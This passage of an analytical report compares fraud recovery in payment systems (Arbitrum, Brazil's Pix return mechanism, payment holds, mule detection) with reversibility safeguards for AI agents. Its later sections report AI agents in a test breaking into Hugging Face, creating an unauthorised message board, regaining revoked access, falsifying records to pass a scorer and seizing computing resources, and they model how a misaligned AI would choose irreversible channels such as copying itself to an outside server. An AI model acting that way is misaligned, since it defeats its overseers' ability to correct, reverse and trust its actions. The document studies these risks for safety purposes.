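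The council's supporters replied that everyone knew it had emergency powers, that it had acted openly, and that a full vote would have come too late. The last point is convincing, because the Bybit thieves converted most of their loot in eleven days, while Bankless' *Arbitrum DAO approves 70M ETH release despite court imposed restraining order* puts the remaining steps before Arbitrum could release the ether at about 35 days. The council also doesn't seem to have been eager to intervene. Steven Goldfeder, whose company develops Arbitrum, said that the council had at first leaned towards doing nothing, according to Index.vn's *Arbitrum's $71M ETH freeze following KelpDAO hack reignites crypto decentralization debate*.

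There is also a good argument for requiring less evidence to freeze money than to give it to someone else, because a later vote can release ether the council froze by mistake, but the council will probably never recover money it lets a thief take. A mistaken freeze can still harm someone who needs the money that month. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, warns that not all the wallets the issuers froze belonged to hackers, and that anyone who receives stolen tokens could have their own wallet blocked.

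This argument supports only the freeze, but the council can do more than freeze funds. The software change that sent the thief's ether to a locked address could have sent it anywhere, including to the council's own members. Because the ledger is public, Arbitrum's users would probably notice such a theft at once, but by then the ether could already be on another network.

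## Holding and tracing payments, 2021–2026: Brazil's Pix and other instant systems

Mules forward stolen money so quickly that a freeze on the first account usually catches little of it. A payment system can respond by holding suspicious payments before they settle, or by following the money into later accounts and freezing it there. Brazil does both on Pix, the instant payment system run by its central bank, Banco Central do Brasil. The bank's review of the system, *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026), counts nearly 80 billion Pix payments in 2025, 71% of them for R$100 or less.

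A Pix payment settles within seconds, and the sending bank can't reverse it. Since 2021, fraud victims have been able to ask for their money back through the Special Return Mechanism (MED, from its Portuguese initials).

### The return procedure in 2025

Suppose a nurse pays R$2,000 to someone who pretends to be renting out a flat. She has 80 days to complain. Banco Central do Brasil's *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2025), a set of training slides, describes the steps under the old rules:

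1. The nurse's bank sends a notice to the bank that received the money.
2. The receiving bank freezes what is left in the account and examines the complaint.
3. If it accepts the complaint, the nurse's bank has 72 hours to request a return.
4. The receiving bank returns what it can. It also marks its customer as a fraudster in a directory that banks consult before each Pix payment.

None of these steps requires the account holder's permission, which some European banks need before they can honour a recall.

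If an incoming payment looks fraudulent, the receiving bank can also freeze the money for up to 72 hours while it investigates, even before anyone complains. Until September 2025 banks could freeze only payments to individuals' accounts, so a fraudster could avoid a freeze by using a company's account.

Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *PixSim*, took the results for 2025 from the central bank's open data. The table covers the money in complaints that banks accepted:

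| What happened to the money | Share |
|---|---:|
| Returned to victims | 9.0% |
| Still missing after a partial return | 29.8% |
| Not returned, too little in the account | 52.3% |
| Not returned, account closed | 1.7% |
| Not returned for other reasons | 7.3% |

Banks accepted fewer than one complaint in five, so the 9% would be lower as a share of all the money people complained about.

The accounts were often empty because mules can forward money within minutes. Zeimarani and colleagues describe a case from the central bank's training material in which five victims paid four mules. Each mule forwarded the money to the same account two to four minutes after it arrived. From there it went to about twenty more accounts. In under five hours, the ring moved R$863,000 through four hops, or transfers from one account to the next. Even if a victim had complained at once, the banks would have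 needed one to three minutes just to pass on the notice.

### Faster freezes

To study how much faster rules could help, Zeimarani and colleagues built a simulation of Pix with about 1.08 million accounts and nearly 36 million payments a month. It includes rings of mules modelled on the R$863,000 case. They divide the time between a payment and a freeze into four parts:

| Part of the delay | 2025 | From February 2026 |
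|---|---|---|
| The victim notices and decides to complain | Median of 20 minutes for 35% of victims, five days for the rest | Same |
| Her bank opens the complaint | Within 30 minutes in 95% of cases | Within 5 minutes in 99% of cases |
| The notice reaches the receiving bank | 1–3 minutes | Same |
| The receiving bank freezes the account | Within 24 hours in 95% of cases | Immediately |

In the simulation's last row for 2025, the receiving bank examines the complaint before it freezes anything. In the central bank's slides, the freeze comes first, so the simulation may overstate how slow the old procedure was.

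The new rules became compulsory on 2 February 2026. They shortened the banks' share of the delay, but not the time victims took to notice the fraud. If one of the quicker victims complains after 20 minutes, her bank might open the complaint in one minute and the notice might arrive two minutes later, so the freeze would take effect after 23 minutes. In the simulation, the first mule typically forwards the money after three minutes. The new rules reduced *T*, as defined for the recovery race in Britain, but not enough for much of the money to still be there.

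The simulation therefore predicted only a small improvement, with the share of accepted money that the MED returned rising from 9.6% under the 2025 rules to 11.4% under the February rules. The actual share rose much more, from 9.0% in 2025 to 14.2% in February–April 2026.

This miss matters because it was the simulation's only test against new recovery data. Zeimarani and colleagues had adjusted the simulation until it reproduced the full and partial returns of 2025, so its close match for that year is unsurprising. They tried each documented rule change, alone and in combination, but none explained the jump. To their credit, they reported the failure instead of adjusting the simulation to fit.

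One likely explanation is that the cases themselves changed. Banks accepted 11% fewer complaints a month than in 2025, and the number of full returns fell by 32%. But the average full return rose from R$604 to R$1,574, and a larger share of the money came back. The central bank also didn't fully enforce the new rules until 10 May, so the figures mix old and new procedures.

### Following the money past the first account

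Even under the February rules, a notice reached only the first account. Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026), a March presentation, scheduled tracing beyond that account for 11 May.

To trace the money, the central directory starts from the victim's payment and looks for later transfers that probably carried it. An algorithm chooses which of these to pursue and notifies the receiving banks. Each bank freezes what it can and has up to seven days to examine the case. The victim's bank then asks for the money back, and the directory sends return requests for one account after another until the victim is fully repaid or no accounts remain.

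The central bank's training slides work through a theft of R$1,000:

| Account, in the order of the requests | Frozen | Returned | Victim's total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudster's account | R$0 | R$0 | R$0 |
| First mule | R$200 | R$200 | R$200 |
| Second mule | R$0 | R$0 | R$200 |
| Third mule | R$50 | R$50 | R$250 |
| Fourth mule | R$800 | R$750 | R$1,000 |

This victim gets everything back under the new rules, mostly because one mule still had plenty of money. Under the old rules, she would have got nothing unless more money later reached the fraudster's account.

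Some of that money may have come from other victims, since mules mix payments from several thefts. The simulation pays victims who share a mule in the order they complain, so a victim who complains late can recover less than one who complains early, even when the bank freezes the account in time.

A return also requires banks to confirm fraud at every step from the victim's payment onward. If one bank rejects its notice, the victim can't recover money from accounts further along that branch, even if their banks confirm the fraud. This rule protects honest sellers. Suppose a mule spends R$300 of stolen money on a bicycle. The seller's bank should find that he did nothing wrong, so the victim can't recover the R$300 from him or from a grocer he later pays with it.

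Since November 2025, banks have also had to report transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the central bank couldn't see before. Bangladesh Bank couldn't follow transfers of this kind in Manila. But tracing still ends when the money leaves Pix, for instance as cash.

According to TNOnline's *BC deve lançar versão 2.0 do Mecanismo Especial de Devolução* (2026), the central bank had to clarify that tracing had been running since 11 May and wasn't waiting for an October launch. Under a smaller change planned for 26 October, each notice to the receiving bank would include the number of layers between its customer and the original theft. This should help the bank judge a transfer from another mule, since the victim's name may not appear in its records.

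### How much tracing could recover

Zeimarani and colleagues could only project the effect of tracing because the central bank's figures on returns then available ended in April 2026. They estimate that with tracing, the MED would return 23.7% of accepted money, compared with 9.6% in their simulation of 2025. Even then, they expect victims to lose 61–72% of what fraudsters take if banks don't stop any payments in advance.

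These figures don't add up to 100% because they're shares of different totals. The 23.7% leaves out money that banks return after freezing a suspicious payment on their own initiative. As shares of everything stolen in the simulation, the results are:

| Rules | Returned through the MED | Returned after a bank's own freeze | Lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 6.5% | 15.0% | 78.5% |
| Tracing, least favourable assumptions | 13.9% | about 14% | 71.7% |
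| Tracing, most favourable assumptions | 24.8% | about 15% | 60.6% |

Under the 2025 rules, banks' own freezes return more than twice as much as the MED, probably because banks don't have to wait for the victim to report the fraud. Zeimarani and colleagues set the frequency of these freezes in the simulation to match the central bank's figures, but did not model how banks spot the payments they freeze.

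The 23.7% projection assumes that the money passes through an average of two accounts and that the central bank traces it for at most two hops. Nobody has published the actual figure for either. The central bank began by tracing only a minority of cases, so results from the first months could well be lower.

Longer chains of mules help victims in the simulation because they leave more money in accounts that tracing can reach. A fraudster who understood this would use fewer accounts and take the money out of Pix sooner. The simulated fraudsters don't adapt to tracing this way, so the projection is probably too optimistic.

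The simulated recovery rate also depends on what mules keep in their accounts. When Zeimarani and colleagues gave the mules ordinary balances and activity in a small test, the MED, Pix's refund mechanism, recovered 79% of the money in accepted refund requests, far above any real figure. They suspect that real mules are active but keep their accounts nearly empty. They haven't yet built a version that matches real activity, balances and recovery rates all at once.

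### Stopping the payment first

A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious outgoing Pix payment for up to 30 minutes by day and 60 minutes at night, and must then execute or refuse it. The money stays in the victim's account during the hold, so if the bank refuses the payment, there is nothing to recover.

Brazil also limits how much a thief can send. A phone or computer that the customer hasn't registered can send at most R$200 at a time and R$1,000 a day. Between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m., transfers from individuals' accounts are limited to R$1,000 unless the customer has raised the limit.

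In the simulation, software scores every payment. Under one rule that Zeimarani and colleagues tested, the software blocks the most suspicious payments and holds the next most suspicious for an analyst. A held payment goes through if no analyst reviews it in time.

With the analysts' hours spread evenly over the day, 52% of the held payments expired like this. With the same hours scheduled to match when payments arrived, only 2% did, and the share of stolen money that victims lost fell from 27% to 12%. A bank could make this change without hiring anyone. But with half as many analysts, 77% of the held payments expired even on the better schedule.

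The size of the benefit depends on assumptions about the analysts. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that half of all reviews take less than six minutes. They also assume that an analyst stops 85% of the payments an intruder makes but only 55% of those a fraudster tricks the customer into making. They have no public source for any of these numbers, or for the mix of scams.

The 12% loss also requires every bank to use the same rule. Banks then stop 56.5% of the stolen money before it leaves the victims, and another 23% gets stuck when a mule tries to forward it. A bank that adopted the rule alone couldn't count on stopping that 23%.

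The fraud-detection software in the simulation may also be unrealistically accurate. Zeimarani and colleagues measure its accuracy as the chance that it ranks a random payment from a victim as more suspicious than a random honest one. That chance is about 95% in the main runs. When it is 82%, victims lose 57% of the money, compared with 78% when banks stop nothing. Nobody has published this measure of accuracy for real banks' software.

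### What holds cost honest customers

In 20 simulated days, the same rule wrongly refused about 400 of roughly 24 million payments. The researchers put the cost of each refusal at R$50 plus 2% of the payment, or about R$32,000 in total. That looks small next to the roughly R$3.25 million that victims had at stake over the same period.

But this leaves out the honest payments that analysts held and then released. The simulated analysts wrongly refuse 3% of the honest payments they review. They made 361 such mistakes, so they must have held about 12,000 honest payments, or one in every 2,000. Pix handles about 5.9 billion payments a month, so the same rate would delay about 3 million honest ones. Most people could probably tolerate an occasional half-hour wait, though it would be a nuisance for someone paying a taxi driver.

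Refusals also become expensive when the software is bad. When the software's chance of ranking a pair of payments correctly fell to 70%, the rule refused about 423,000 honest payments. Stolen money and wrongful refusals together cost 7.8 times the amount that victims had at stake, so the banks would have done better to let every payment through.

### Holds in other countries

A 30-minute hold gives a bank enough time to phone a customer, but a frightened or stubborn customer may need longer. Since October 2024, British law has let a bank delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The bank needs reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has committed fraud, and it can wait only as long as it needs to contact the customer or others, such as the police. It must normally tell the customer the reason for the delay, and cover any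 interest or charges that the customer incurs because of it.

The British refund rule gives banks a reason to use this power, but the rule's effect is hard to measure because banks tightened other controls at about the same time.

In Singapore, the Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, deals with victims who refuse to believe they are being cheated. The police can order banks to stop such a person from sending money for up to 30 days, and extend the order up to five times. This could help someone who has spent months putting savings into a fake investment, whom a half-hour delay would do little to protect. It also lets the police overrule adults about their own money, and sometimes the police will be wrong.

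Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, protects companies in the industries it covers from liability when they act in good faith to disrupt a suspected scam. The protection applies while they investigate, for up to 28 days. This gives a bank less reason to fear that a customer will sue it for delaying a payment.

The European Union's 2024 regulation on instant payments leaves banks much less time, because the money must reach the recipient within ten seconds. Software can refuse a payment in that time, but nobody can phone the customer. Instead, banks have to check whether the recipient's name matches the account before the customer approves the payment.

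### Finding mules before victims complain

Banks could also look for mule accounts directly, which is how India has tried to deal with fast payments. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (Ahmad and Deodhar, 2026) reports that a national registry has given Indian banks the details of more than two million accounts that received money directly from victims.

Ahmad and Deodhar trained software on five years of Indian bank records to recognise mules from their transactions and their links to other accounts. The software found nine in ten of the mules in the test data and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other accounts. Of the accounts it flagged, 83% were mules.

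That last figure would be much lower if mules were rarer than in the data, where they made up 2.6% of accounts. Suppose a bank has a million customers and one in a thousand is a mule. The software would find 900 of the 1,000 mules but also flag about 5,000 honest customers, so only 15% of the flagged accounts would belong to mules. The software might also find mules too late, because the researchers let it use each mule's history up to the day before the bank's investigation ended. By then, many mules had probably passed on the money.

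Singapore's OCBC bank has tested similar software on live accounts. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), OCBC's staff report that analysts confirmed 89% of the software's alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the bank's older rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, so confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month. But the software scores 20,000–30,000 cases a week and analysts can investigate only about 100, so the bank can't know how many mules it missed among the rest.

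According to Toh, one service in Britain follows money across several payment systems and looks for suspicious accounts. In a separate pilot, software from the operator of Faster Payments detected 56% of APP scam payments. That rate is hard to judge without knowing how many honest payments the software also flagged.

### Using the return procedure to steal

Exame's *Pix amplia prazo de estornos para evitar golpes* (2026) describes a common scam that abuses the MED. Suppose a fraudster sends R$800 to a baker, tells her it was a mistake and asks her to return the money to a different account. After she does, he reports his original payment as fraud, and the MED takes R$800 from her account.

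| Step | Fraudster's balance | Baker's balance |
|---|---:|---:|
| He pays her R$800 | −R$800 | +R$800 |
| She sends R$800 to his other account | R$0 | R$0 |
| The MED returns his original payment | +R$800 | −R$800 |

The baker can avoid the scam by using Pix's return function, which undoes the original payment instead of creating a new one, so the fraudster has nothing left to reclaim.

If the baker has already lost the money, she can contest the return. On 1 September 2026 the central bank raised the time limit for doing so from 30 to 80 days, matching the limit for ordinary victims. Diario de Pernambuco's *Como é a nova regra do Pix que pode ajudar a inibir golpes* (2026) presents the change as protection for shopkeepers. It will help people who notice late, but as in other Pix frauds, the fraudster has probably emptied his account by then.

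Making complaints easier may also have encouraged invalid ones. Since October 2025, banks have had to let customers start an MED complaint in their app. Zeimarani and colleagues note that complaints then rose and banks accepted a smaller share of them. Some of the rejected complaints may have been honest mistakes or disputes with sellers, so the lower acceptance rate doesn't show how much deliberate abuse there was. In March 2026, the central bank asked banks how to prevent misuse of the app, and it planned new rules for October.

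A false fraud complaint can harm the recipient of a payment more than losing the money would. If the receiving bank accepts the complaint, it marks its customer as a fraudster and must then reject any Pix payment she sends or receives, except returns. The mark lasts five years, and other banks can see it. In September 2026 the central bank gave customers a formal way to challenge a mark, with a decision due within seven days.

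## AI agents and actions that cannot be undone, 2025–2026

Banks hold suspicious payments because they can recover so little afterwards. Developers of AI agents also have to choose between checking an action first and trying to undo it later. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step plans and changes the outside world along the way. For a weekend in Lisbon, an agent can book a hotel, pay for it and email the dates to the user's friends, whereas a chatbot would only suggest the hotel.

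Zhai and colleagues separate what an agent has in its working memory from what it has changed in the world. A developer can always delete the memory of the booking, but the hotel will still expect a guest. Developers have three main ways to limit such mistakes:

- A snapshot is a copy of a file or database that software saves before the agent changes it.
- A compensating action makes up for an earlier one without erasing it, such as cancelling the hotel for a fee or emailing a correction.
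- An approval step makes the agent wait for a person's consent before it does something that nobody could undo.

An approval step is much like a hold on a payment, and a compensating action is like the new payment that returns money after a successful recall. Snapshots wouldn't work well for payments, because restoring yesterday's balances at a bank would also undo everyone else's transactions.

Suppose an agent planning a June conference compares venues, books one, hires a caterer and emails 200 invitations. Then its user moves the conference to July. Software designed by Zhai and colleagues finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new date and cannot be exactly undone, here the venue booking. It keeps the venue comparison, cancels or corrects everything from the booking onward, and replans the rest. In 1,008 test runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, the software did about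 as well as starting over while discarding only about a fifteenth as many finished steps. But the tools were simulated, so the tests did not show whether a real caterer would agree to a cancellation.

An agent cannot unsend the 200 emails, however well it plans. Zhai and colleagues conclude that an agent can adapt to new instructions only as far as its earlier actions are reversible. They measure reversibility by *ρ*, the share of the agent's tools that either change nothing or have an exact undo. They claim that a run of *n* steps will include, on average, at least (1 − *ρ*)*n* actions that are hard or impossible to undo. If 3 of an agent's 12 tools have effects that are hard to undo, *ρ* is 0.75, and a run of 12 steps should include at least 3 such actions on average.

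This is true only if the agent uses those tools at least as often as the others, but it might read eleven web pages and send one email. The ratio is also a poor guide to safety because one irreversible tool can be enough to do serious harm.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a scale of five Reversibility Classes, with a suggested rule for each:

| Class | What it takes to recover | Suggested rule |
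|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact prior state | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A further action with an acceptable result, at a known and limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Never act without approval |

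A change can be completely undone only if a full record of the prior state exists, whoever is undoing the change already has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A bank that recalls a payment usually lacks the authority to restore the prior state by itself, because another bank controls the account that holds the money.

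Suppose an agent changes a figure in a private budget file. If the software saved the old version and nobody else has opened the file, the agent can restore it exactly, so the edit is R1. Undoing the change is harder if a colleague adds a paragraph before anyone notices the mistake. Waghmare and Sufi tested eight cases in which someone had edited the file after the agent. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all eight. Merging the versions preserved it in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, both edits changed the same line, and the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve the conflict.

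A refund is usually R2. If an agent charges a customer $100 twice, it can refund the second charge, but the shop may have to pay a fee and the customer is $100 short until the refund arrives. If the agent refunds the wrong person, the shop needs a stranger or his bank to return the money, so the mistake is at least R3.

A message that an agent publishes is R4 from the start, because people who have read it will still know what it said even if the agent deletes it a minute later.

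Tools are hard to classify in advance. With help from AI, Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use, including 333 as having no effect, 115 as irreversible and 31 as restorable. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, again with AI suggestions, and rated 148. Only 75 of these ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were higher. The sample included all 31 tools originally labelled restorable, but Sufi rated only two tools in the sample as restorable. Part of the disagreement was over whether to assume that an outsider might see the change.

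### How often an agent would have to ask

Waghmare and Sufi also went through 2,158 recorded runs to see where different rules would have paused the agent for approval. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted instructions in the material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could link 29 of the successes to a particular action.

| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs |
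|---|---:|---:|
| Ask before severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard applies the five classes and adds a rule about leaks. Once an agent has read any data, the guard classifies contact with an unapproved outside address as irreversible, because the agent could be passing on what it read. This rule accounts for all 11 extra attacks that the guard paused. If the guard treated visits to web pages as ordinary reading, it would pause only 18 attacks.

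The guard would also have interrupted 651 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, or about 85%. Asking for approval before any change would have been no better. People who get that many requests may start approving them without reading them.

Waghmare and Sufi do not claim that the guard would have prevented harm. Nobody paused these agents, so the recordings can't show whether a person would have refused the right actions or what the agent would have tried next. All the runs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

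### Agents that move cryptocurrency

When an agent sends cryptocurrency to the wrong address, usually nobody can reverse the transfer. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) therefore concentrates on the moments before and just after the agent signs a transaction. Yin's company, Datumpont AI, runs a wallet that people control by typing ordinary requests.

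Let *τ* be the transaction that the software shows the user. Yin wants every request to end with either no transaction at all or *τ* exactly once. There are three ways to fail, and the software has safeguards against each:

- A different transaction might go through, so the software can't sign anything until someone with permission has confirmed *τ*.
- The transaction might go through twice. If the network doesn't confirm it in time, the software reports the result as uncertain, and the agent has to check the ledger before trying again.
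- An altered version might go through. The software checks the balance just before signing and refuses if there is too little, instead of sending a smaller amount.

Yin proves that these safeguards, with a few related ones, rule out all three failures if the code is correct. For a time, a bug could make the software read the word "false" as a yes, so it treated a transaction as confirmed when the user hadn't confirmed it. Before the rule about checking the ledger was added, a mistaken report of failure also led to a second swap of 200 USDT.

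The proof doesn't cover misunderstandings. If a user asks to send one coin and the software shows ten, she can notice the error before she confirms. But if the agent works while she is asleep, only its permissions limit it, and permission to make transfers lets it send ten coins as well as one.

Yin tested the system with 60 requests designed to provoke failures. The table gives the share of requests that each model handled correctly:

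| Model | Without the safeguards | With them | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude | 10.2% | 81.7% | 71.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7-highspeed | 10.0% | 86.7% | 76.7 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 56.7% | 60.0% | 3.3 |

The Gemini model gained so little because it was already cautious. Without the safeguards, it declined to use the tools that move money in 46 of the 60 cases. Yin concludes that a developer who tests safeguards on a single model could report a benefit of almost any size.

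The two large gains probably overstate what the safeguards would do in practice. When testing models without the safeguards, Yin recorded only whether a model asked to use a tool that moves money, and never ran the tool or gave the model a chance to reconsider. Yin also counted showing a preview as correct whenever the transaction shouldn't go ahead, and only the protected system had previews. Much of the gain may come from the preview alone. Removing another safeguard, the balance check, changed the results by less than four points.

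Both papers are preprints from small companies that tested their own safeguards, and neither tests an agent that tries to get around them. Yin assumes the software makes mistakes but isn't hostile. In the runs Waghmare and Sufi used, the attacker was an outsider who had planted instructions. An agent that chose its actions to avoid correction could look for a tool with the wrong label, or for a bug like the one that turned "false" into a yes. Safeguards that catch honest mistakes might do much worse against such an agent.

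### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, with reduced safeguards, to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Most of the activity came from an internal research model.

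The agents were supposed to work in isolation. OpenAI gave investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to the agents' transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 joined the attack.

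OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems. Some of the damage was much easier to repair than the rest:

| What the agents did | What the companies did afterwards | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| Took control of machines | Hugging Face rebuilt its machines, and OpenAI started rebuilding a cluster | R3 |
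| Obtained passwords and keys | Hugging Face revoked and replaced the ones affected | R3 |
| Created administrator accounts at OpenAI | OpenAI removed 22 of them | R3 |
| Copied private code and data | The companies could delete only the copies they could reach | R4 |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. So it probably didn't have to restore much that its customers used. But the agents had copied some private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face could delete the public copy, but not any copy that somebody had already downloaded.

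A fraud victim who gets her $10,000 back has recovered the loss. Hugging Face still had its own copy of the stolen data, but the data was no longer secret, and nobody could undo that.

### Repairs that didn't last

On 27 June, according to OpenAI, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but the responders on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI first cleaned up on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded a server for software packages. It took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built a new board by a different method.

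In a similar incident on 19 July, agents running another internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. To undo the earlier agents' actions, OpenAI needed to find everything they had left behind as well as repair the systems they had changed.

OpenAI could also withdraw the model. By 23 July it reported it had shut down all work with that family of models and locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Six days later it found one more version still running and shut that down too. Withdrawing the models made them less likely to attack again, but did not affect the data they had already copied.

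### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to pass the test, and investigators disagree mainly about how the break-in was meant to help. The investigators inferred this motive from the agents' actions, messages and written reasoning, which may not fully reflect what drove the agents.

METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver, but it also says most agents already had the correct answer and worried that the scorer would reject it because of how they got it. An agent that already has the answer has little reason to steal it, so METR's explanation fits the later part of the attack better. Some agents were probably looking for solutions when they first reached the internet.

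OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check that the agents feared, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. The same article suggests that the models may not have considered their actions cheating. The August reports make that harder to believe. OpenAI quotes an agent that described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" but went ahead, and METR found that agents joined in despite recognising that it was outside their task.

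The agents also tried to falsify or delete records of their actions because they expected the scorer to read them. METR found successful, small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This tampering is the clearest sign that the agents planned around someone else's checks. They did it to pass the test, apparently not to stop OpenAI from undoing their work, but false records could still make that work harder to undo.

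The evidence for this is unusually detailed, but it has limits. METR had about 1,300 transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though it admits the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove confidential material from the published report. METR says it noted in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions.

### Taking access and computing power

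The agents acquired resources that nobody had offered them. They took over machines at Hugging Face and an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. They used the application as a base for further attacks. On 19 July they gained full control of a computing cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI also describes an earlier, unrelated case from May in which agents used other people's exposed credentials to set up a small web service on Hugging Face.

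The agents seem to have sought these resources mostly to finish their tasks. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. METR notes that some tasks were impossible because the weakness the agent was supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. An agent that keeps trying to complete such a task has to look beyond the tools it was given.

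But some agents did more than their own tasks required. According to OpenAI, they began to collect access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. METR found agents that ran experiments for the others at the risk of failing their own tasks. This behavior is harder to explain as each agent trying to raise its own score.

Training may partly explain this behavior. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the testing environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that the training then reinforced them. The agents may therefore have learned to gather access out of habit, with no plan for using it after the test.

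## Would a misaligned AI choose the irreversible channel?

An agent that makes honest mistakes will make most of them with the tools it uses most. An AI that planned around its developers' corrections could instead save its harmful actions for the few tools whose effects the developers can't undo.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose developers can undo 90% of the harm from 98% of an agent's actions, but only 5% of the harm from the other 2%. If every action is equally likely to go wrong and does equal harm, they can undo 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 5%, or 88.3% of the total. If an adversary always picks the rare kind of action, they can undo only 5%. The table shows what happens if the developers improve recovery from one kind of action or the other:

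| Improvement | Harm from errors they can undo | Harm from an adversary they can undo |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 88.3% | 5% |
| Common actions, from 90% to 95% | 93.2% | 5% |
| Rare actions, from 5% to 50% | 89.2% | 50% |

Developers who worried only about errors would improve recovery from the common actions, which does nothing against an adversary.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, calculate the risk from errors. If each of *N* actions independently has a chance *p* of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *p* is one in 10,000 and the AI takes 10,000 actions, that chance is about 63%. But an adversary's actions aren't independent. It could behave perfectly 9,999 times and do its damage in the last action, so a low past error rate is little reassurance. Shu and Wei propose giving AI systems no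 authority over irreversible decisions, which at least doesn't require knowing *p*.

### What a channel is worth

Whether an adversary would pick the irreversible action depends on what it costs. We can write the value of a channel, meaning a way of getting something done, as

value = *g*(1 − *r*) − *k*

where *g* is what the AI gains if the effect lasts, *r* is the chance that someone reverses it, and *k* is the cost of using the channel.

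Suppose a misaligned AI wants more computing power, which is worth 100 to it. It could raise its own quota on the company's computers, which is easy to do and easy to reverse. Or it could copy itself to a server outside the company, which is harder to do and much harder to reverse. These numbers are also invented:

| Channel | *g* | *r* | *k* | Value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Raise its own quota | 100 | 0.60 | 5 | 35 |
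| Copy itself to an outside server | 100 | 0.05 | 40 | 55 |
| The same, after the company adds safeguards | 100 | 0.05 | 65 | 30 |

The AI prefers the outside server when the server costs 40, and the quota when the server costs 65. It switches at 60, where the server's extra cost equals the gain multiplied by the difference in the chance of reversal (100 × 0.55 = 55). If the gain were 1,000, the extra cost would have to reach 550 before the AI switched, so safeguards that are adequate for small gains may fail for larger ones.

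A thief who uses a money mule makes a similar calculation. In Florêncio and Herley's example, he gave up $900 of a $9,000 transfer. That is worth doing if it lowers the chance of losing the money by more than ten percentage points, so the mule was well worth the $900 when the bank recovered 75% or more of stolen money.

An AI also risks discovery. Let *d* be the chance that its developers detect what it did and shut it down, and *L* be what it would lose if shut down. We subtract *dL* from the value of each channel. Suppose *d* is 5% for the quota and 20% for the original server. If *L* is 50, the quota is worth 32.5 and the server 45. If *L* is 200, they are worth 25 and 15, so the AI prefers the quota. An AI that expects to achieve a lot later therefore has more reason to avoid conspicuous actions now.

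But a copy on an outside server might keep working after the developers shut down the original. The AI would then lose little from a shutdown, and the server would again be the better choice.

### Four premises

To conclude that a misaligned AI would actually choose an irreversible channel, we need four premises:

1. Its goal requires the effect to last.
2. It can tell which effects its developers can undo.
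3. It expects them to try.
4. It can reach a channel they can't reverse, at a cost worth paying.

All four hold for a professional thief, who wants to keep the money and has seen banks take it back. The case that they would hold for an AI rests mostly on an argument about goals in general. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, protect their goals from modification and acquire resources, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. His best-known example is a robot built only to play chess, which has a reason to resist being switched off because it can't win if that happens.

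Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, and an agent can have good reason to do something without feeling one, as most people do when they file their tax returns.

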